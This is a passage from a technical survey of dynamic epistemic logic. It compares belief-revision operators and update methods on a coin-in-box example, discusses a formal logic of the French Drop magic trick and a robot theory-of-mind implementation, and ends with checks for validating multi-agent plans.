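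Thielscher and Son then test three revision operators. The first, full-meet revision, adds information that fits the agent's beliefs. If the information does not fit, the operator resets the whole state to one in which nobody knows any facts, and adds it there. This operator satisfies all the postulates for a single revision but only three of the five for repeated revision. The second operator uses an event model. It also satisfies all the postulates for a single revision, but it satisfies most of those for repeated revision only under restrictions. The third changes just enough facts in every world the agent considers possible to make the information true there. It satisfies all the postulates if the single-agent method it uses to change the facts satisfies the original postulates.

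In the coin room, suppose C receives the information that the box is open and the coin is heads up, which contradicts C's belief that the box is closed. Full-meet revision resets everyone's beliefs, so A forgets which side is up. The postulates allow this because they require old beliefs to be kept only when the new information contradicts none of them.

With the third operator, A keeps her knowledge. C believes the new information and still believes that A does not know the side. But C's links from the changed worlds lead back to unchanged ones, where the box is closed, so C believes that the box is open and also that C believes it is closed. C's beliefs are consistent but no longer satisfy the other two conditions of KD45. The postulates do not rule this out because they constrain only beliefs about the facts. The paper leaves beliefs about beliefs to future work.

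The methods disagree most about A's secret:

| Method | C's beliefs about the coin and the box | Does C believe that A knows the side? | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product update, with or without the mA* repair | every formula | yes, and also that she does not | C's beliefs are inconsistent |
| Son and colleagues' update, unreachable worlds deleted | heads, open | yes | none |
| Son and colleagues' update, all worlds kept | heads, open | C is unsure | none |
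| Full-meet revision | heads, open | no, C believes she does not | A forgets the side |
| Thielscher and Son's third operator | heads, open | no, C believes she does not | C is wrong about its own beliefs |

The revision operators also cannot simply replace the update for a peek, because the second and third treat everyone except the agent who receives the information as oblivious, but A and B are watching C look into the box.

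### Missing an action and seeing a different one

C's false beliefs come from something C did not see, whereas a magician's audience draws the wrong conclusion from something it did see. Icard and Fervari analyse the French Drop, in which a performer holds a coin in her left hand, pretends to pass it to her right hand and keeps it hidden in her left. They call hiding the coin "dissimulation" and pretending to pass it "simulation". Their logic has special facts for each agent observing that something is true, and separate ones for observing that it is false. Announcements change what agents believe, visual actions change what they observe, and both can be untruthful.

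A standard event model shows how the trick differs from distraction. The trick needs one event in which the coin stays in the left hand and another in which it moves to the right. The first event happens, but the spectators' only link from it leads to the second, so they form a new false belief that the coin is in the right hand. When A peeks while C is distracted, C's only link leads to "nothing happens", so C keeps an old belief.

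By distracting C, A can leave C with outdated beliefs, such as that the box is closed, but she cannot make C believe that the coin is tails up, because C never had an opinion about it. That would require a false announcement or a staged action, and mA* allows neither.

Looking again causes the same problem for the spectators as for C. When the performer opens her right hand, it is empty, but the coin is in that hand in every world the spectators consider possible. The ordinary product update would leave them believing everything, including contradictions. Icard and Fervari's analysis includes the spectators' surprise.

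Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, tested whether a machine can track such beliefs outside a written example. A perception system based on neural networks turns what their humanoid robot sees into actions in DEL. The robot can work out what people believe about the scene and about one another's beliefs, and it passes a range of false-belief tasks with human participants. It can also offer people information they lack. This is good evidence that a program can track what absent or inattentive people have missed without a modeller describing each event by hand, but weaker evidence about what those people think happened, because false-belief tasks normally give them no reason to be suspicious.

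### Checks on a finished plan

A planner or modeller can look for these problems before anyone acts:

1. Before each step, check that every agent who will observe it considers it possible, along with whatever it will reveal to that agent. This catches C's peek, because C believes that the box is closed.
2. After each step, check that every agent has at least one link from every reachable world. If an agent has none, any goal about its beliefs may be true for the wrong reason.
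3. Extend the plan by letting each distracted agent look again and inspect what changed. If a secret has to last, the goal must still hold afterwards.
4. Run the plan again with distracted agents who suspect that something happened, and see which goals survive.
5. For each observer, compare whom it believes to be watching with what it believes they have learned. In the original mA*, this reveals that B thinks C watched the box open and still believes it is closed.
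6. If the planner uses an update that can add links, repeat the calculation without deleting or merging any worlds. If the answers differ, the prediction depends on how the planner stores the state.
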